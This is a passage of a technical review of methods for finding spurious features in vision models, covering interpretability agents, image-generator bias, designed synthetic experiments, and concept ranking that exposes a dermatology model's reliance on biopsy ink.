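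Another ten classifiers each had two planted attributes. Five gave a high score only when both attributes were present, and the agent identified both attributes in four of them. The other five required only one of the two for a high score, and the agent identified both in one of them. With so few classifiers, these success rates are very uncertain. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate from 28% to over 99%.

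The researchers suggest that the agent struggled with either-or rules because it stopped once it had found one attribute. That can explain only one of its failures, since in three of the five cases it found neither attribute. For a detector that preferred benches made of wood or on a beach, the agent settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". As in Casper's challenge, looking for a single property is an easy mistake to make when a class has two separate parts.

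### Errors from image generators

An agent can misjudge a classifier if the image generator it uses draws the wrong picture. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector scores images of men higher, the agent can hardly discover this from such images, because it has almost no images of other people to compare them with.

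They tested the problem by varying how often the generator drew a man when the agent requested "a person", from never to always. The agent found the detector's preference for men every time, but needed more rounds when the generator also favoured men. In another test, they replaced half of the agent's requests with empty text, which produced unrelated pictures. The agent noticed in 80% of these trials and either changed its approach or ignored the pictures.

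Li and colleagues also used real photographs to check five of the agent's explanations for widely used models. For CLIP, the score measures how well an image matches a phrase. For YOLOv8, an object detector, it measures how confidently the model detects the object. The table gives the average score for photographs with and without the property the agent identified.

| Model and target | Generated images, with and without | Real photographs, with and without |
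|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

All five differences go in the predicted direction, which the researchers consider strong support. The size of the effect doesn't carry over well, though. It shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses and grows from 0.03 to 0.15 for bikers. The larger differences for YOLOv8 may also have other causes. For example, the agent found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, but pedestrians on crosswalks may be closer to the camera than other pedestrians.

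### Designed experiments with synthetic images

When a computer program draws the images, researchers can vary several properties at once and still separate their effects. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) applies this idea to vision models, using experimental designs that go back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1930s.

In a small design, for example, three properties that can each be present or absent give eight combinations, but the researcher draws only four of them.

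| Image | Water | Horizon | Fog | Logit if water adds 5 | Logit if water and a horizon together add 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 |

Each property appears in two of the four images, and each other property appears in only one of those two. Under the first rule, images with water average 9 and those without average 4, while the average is 6.5 with or without a horizon and with or without fog. With these four images, we can correctly distinguish the effect of water from that of the horizon, which we could not do with the ten photographs of ships.

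Under the second rule, the average difference is 2.5 for each of water, the horizon and fog, so the design wrongly suggests that fog has an effect. Drawing all eight combinations would reveal the mistake. Sarkar suggests that eight images are enough to separate the effects of five properties with two settings each, but this holds only if no two properties interact as water and the horizon do here. A standard design that protects against such interactions needs 16 images.

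Sarkar measures the model's error on each image instead of a class score. For each property, an analysis of variance then calculates

$F = \frac{\text{variation between the averages for different settings}}{\text{variation among images with the same setting}}$

where each kind of variation is an average that allows for the number of settings and images. A value near 1 means that the property has no detectable effect on the error.

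In the first test, a network learned to name simple shapes from 30,000 images with two planted flaws. The horizontal position of a shape always revealed which shape it was, and the training images covered only a small range of orientations. Sarkar then tested the network on 5,000 images without these flaws.

| Property | Flaw in the training images | F |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | None (this is the correct answer) | 219.7 |
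| Orientation | Only a small range | 45.9 |
| Size | None | 5.8 |
| Horizontal position | Revealed the shape | 2.1 |
| Vertical position | None | 1.5 |

The analysis clearly picked out orientation. It also found a significant effect for horizontal position, and Sarkar counts both flaws as correctly identified. But size and vertical position had significant effects too, although neither had a planted flaw, so someone who didn't know which flaws were planted would have had little reason to single out horizontal position.

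The choice to measure errors probably explains the weak result. Suppose squares always appeared on the left in training, and the network learned to rely entirely on position. In the test images, it would do well on squares on the left but badly on other shapes there, while on the right it would do well on a different shape and badly on squares. Its average error could therefore be about the same at every position. Sorting the images by the "square" logit would reveal the flaw much more clearly, because every kind of shape would score higher on the left. Sarkar acknowledges that analysing one property at a time may not be enough when properties work together.

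Adding synthetic training images chosen to correct the two flaws raised the network's accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. The same number of images drawn at random from the full range raised it to 82.4%, so the improvement isn't strong evidence for the diagnosis. The analysis did better at finding flaws in a second test, where the training scenes varied only the objects' material and kept five other properties fixed. It flagged four of those five, missing only the camera angle, and correctly found no effect of material.

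Sarkar also shows how a faulty generator can mislead the analysis. In one generator, changing the drawing style also changed an object's size, making it 30% larger in one style and 21% smaller in another. The $F$ value for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and the value for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, so a researcher would have attributed an effect of size to style. Sarkar could detect this by comparing the results with those from a perfect generator, which researchers who work with realistic photographs don't have. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) warns that its method can mistake a relevant feature for a spurious one, or the reverse, if the generator mixes features.

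### Known causes and misleading names

A method for finding causes should also work when its test images contain a misleading correlation. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested this with models that answer questions about images. Their method starts with a long list of concepts, including the 20,000 most common English words. A network like CLIP rates how well each word fits each image, and a linear regression finds the direction $v_k$ in the target model's activity that best predicts the ratings for word $k$. The importance of the word is

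$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_{a_i} S \cdot v_k$

where $a_i$ is the model's internal activity for image $i$, $S$ is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to an answer such as "malignant", and $N$ is the number of images. The formula estimates how much the answer would change if the model's activity moved slightly toward the concept.

The researchers trained models on drawings of simple objects so that they would know what caused the models' outputs. One feature, such as a colour, went with the answer in both the training and test images. A second feature counted against the answer in training but usually appeared alongside it in the test images. Their method identified the true direction of the second feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that only looked for correlations between features and outputs. Both methods almost always got the first feature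 right. This is unusually clear evidence that a correlational method can fail on a new set of images even when the model hasn't changed.

The method did poorly when the relevant feature was an object's position in the image. It also depended on the choice of words. In two of the eight pairs of features, the names the researchers had expected to work, such as "empty" and "filled", had no significant effect. They used "loops" and "spots" instead. They could recognise the problem because they knew which features mattered, but someone studying an unfamiliar model might have concluded that the model didn't use the feature.

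In photographs of skin, the concepts "tattoo" and "purpura" (a type of purple rash) seemed to make one model more likely to answer "malignant". The images that best matched these concepts showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a spot for biopsy, not tattoos or rashes. The researchers predicted that adding ink would raise the probability of "malignant" on darker skin in every condition, but on lighter skin only when the prompt contained no worked examples. They tested this by painting dots onto generated pictures of skin, and both predictions were correct.

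This experiment follows most of the procedure above. The researchers formed a hypothesis, made a specific prediction that could have failed, and changed only the suspected cause. They also found that a model was less likely to answer "malignant" for pictures of faces and necks than for pictures of plain skin. That evidence is weaker because they compared separately generated pictures, which may have differed in other ways.

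Methods that describe images in words would have more trouble with the images that Liu and colleagues sampled from their digit classifiers. A captioning program would probably describe most of those from the small convolutional network as static, regardless of their logits. It is also unlikely to produce the hypothesis that a network counts the pixels that are exactly black. A person would have to think of that, but a program could then test it in seconds.
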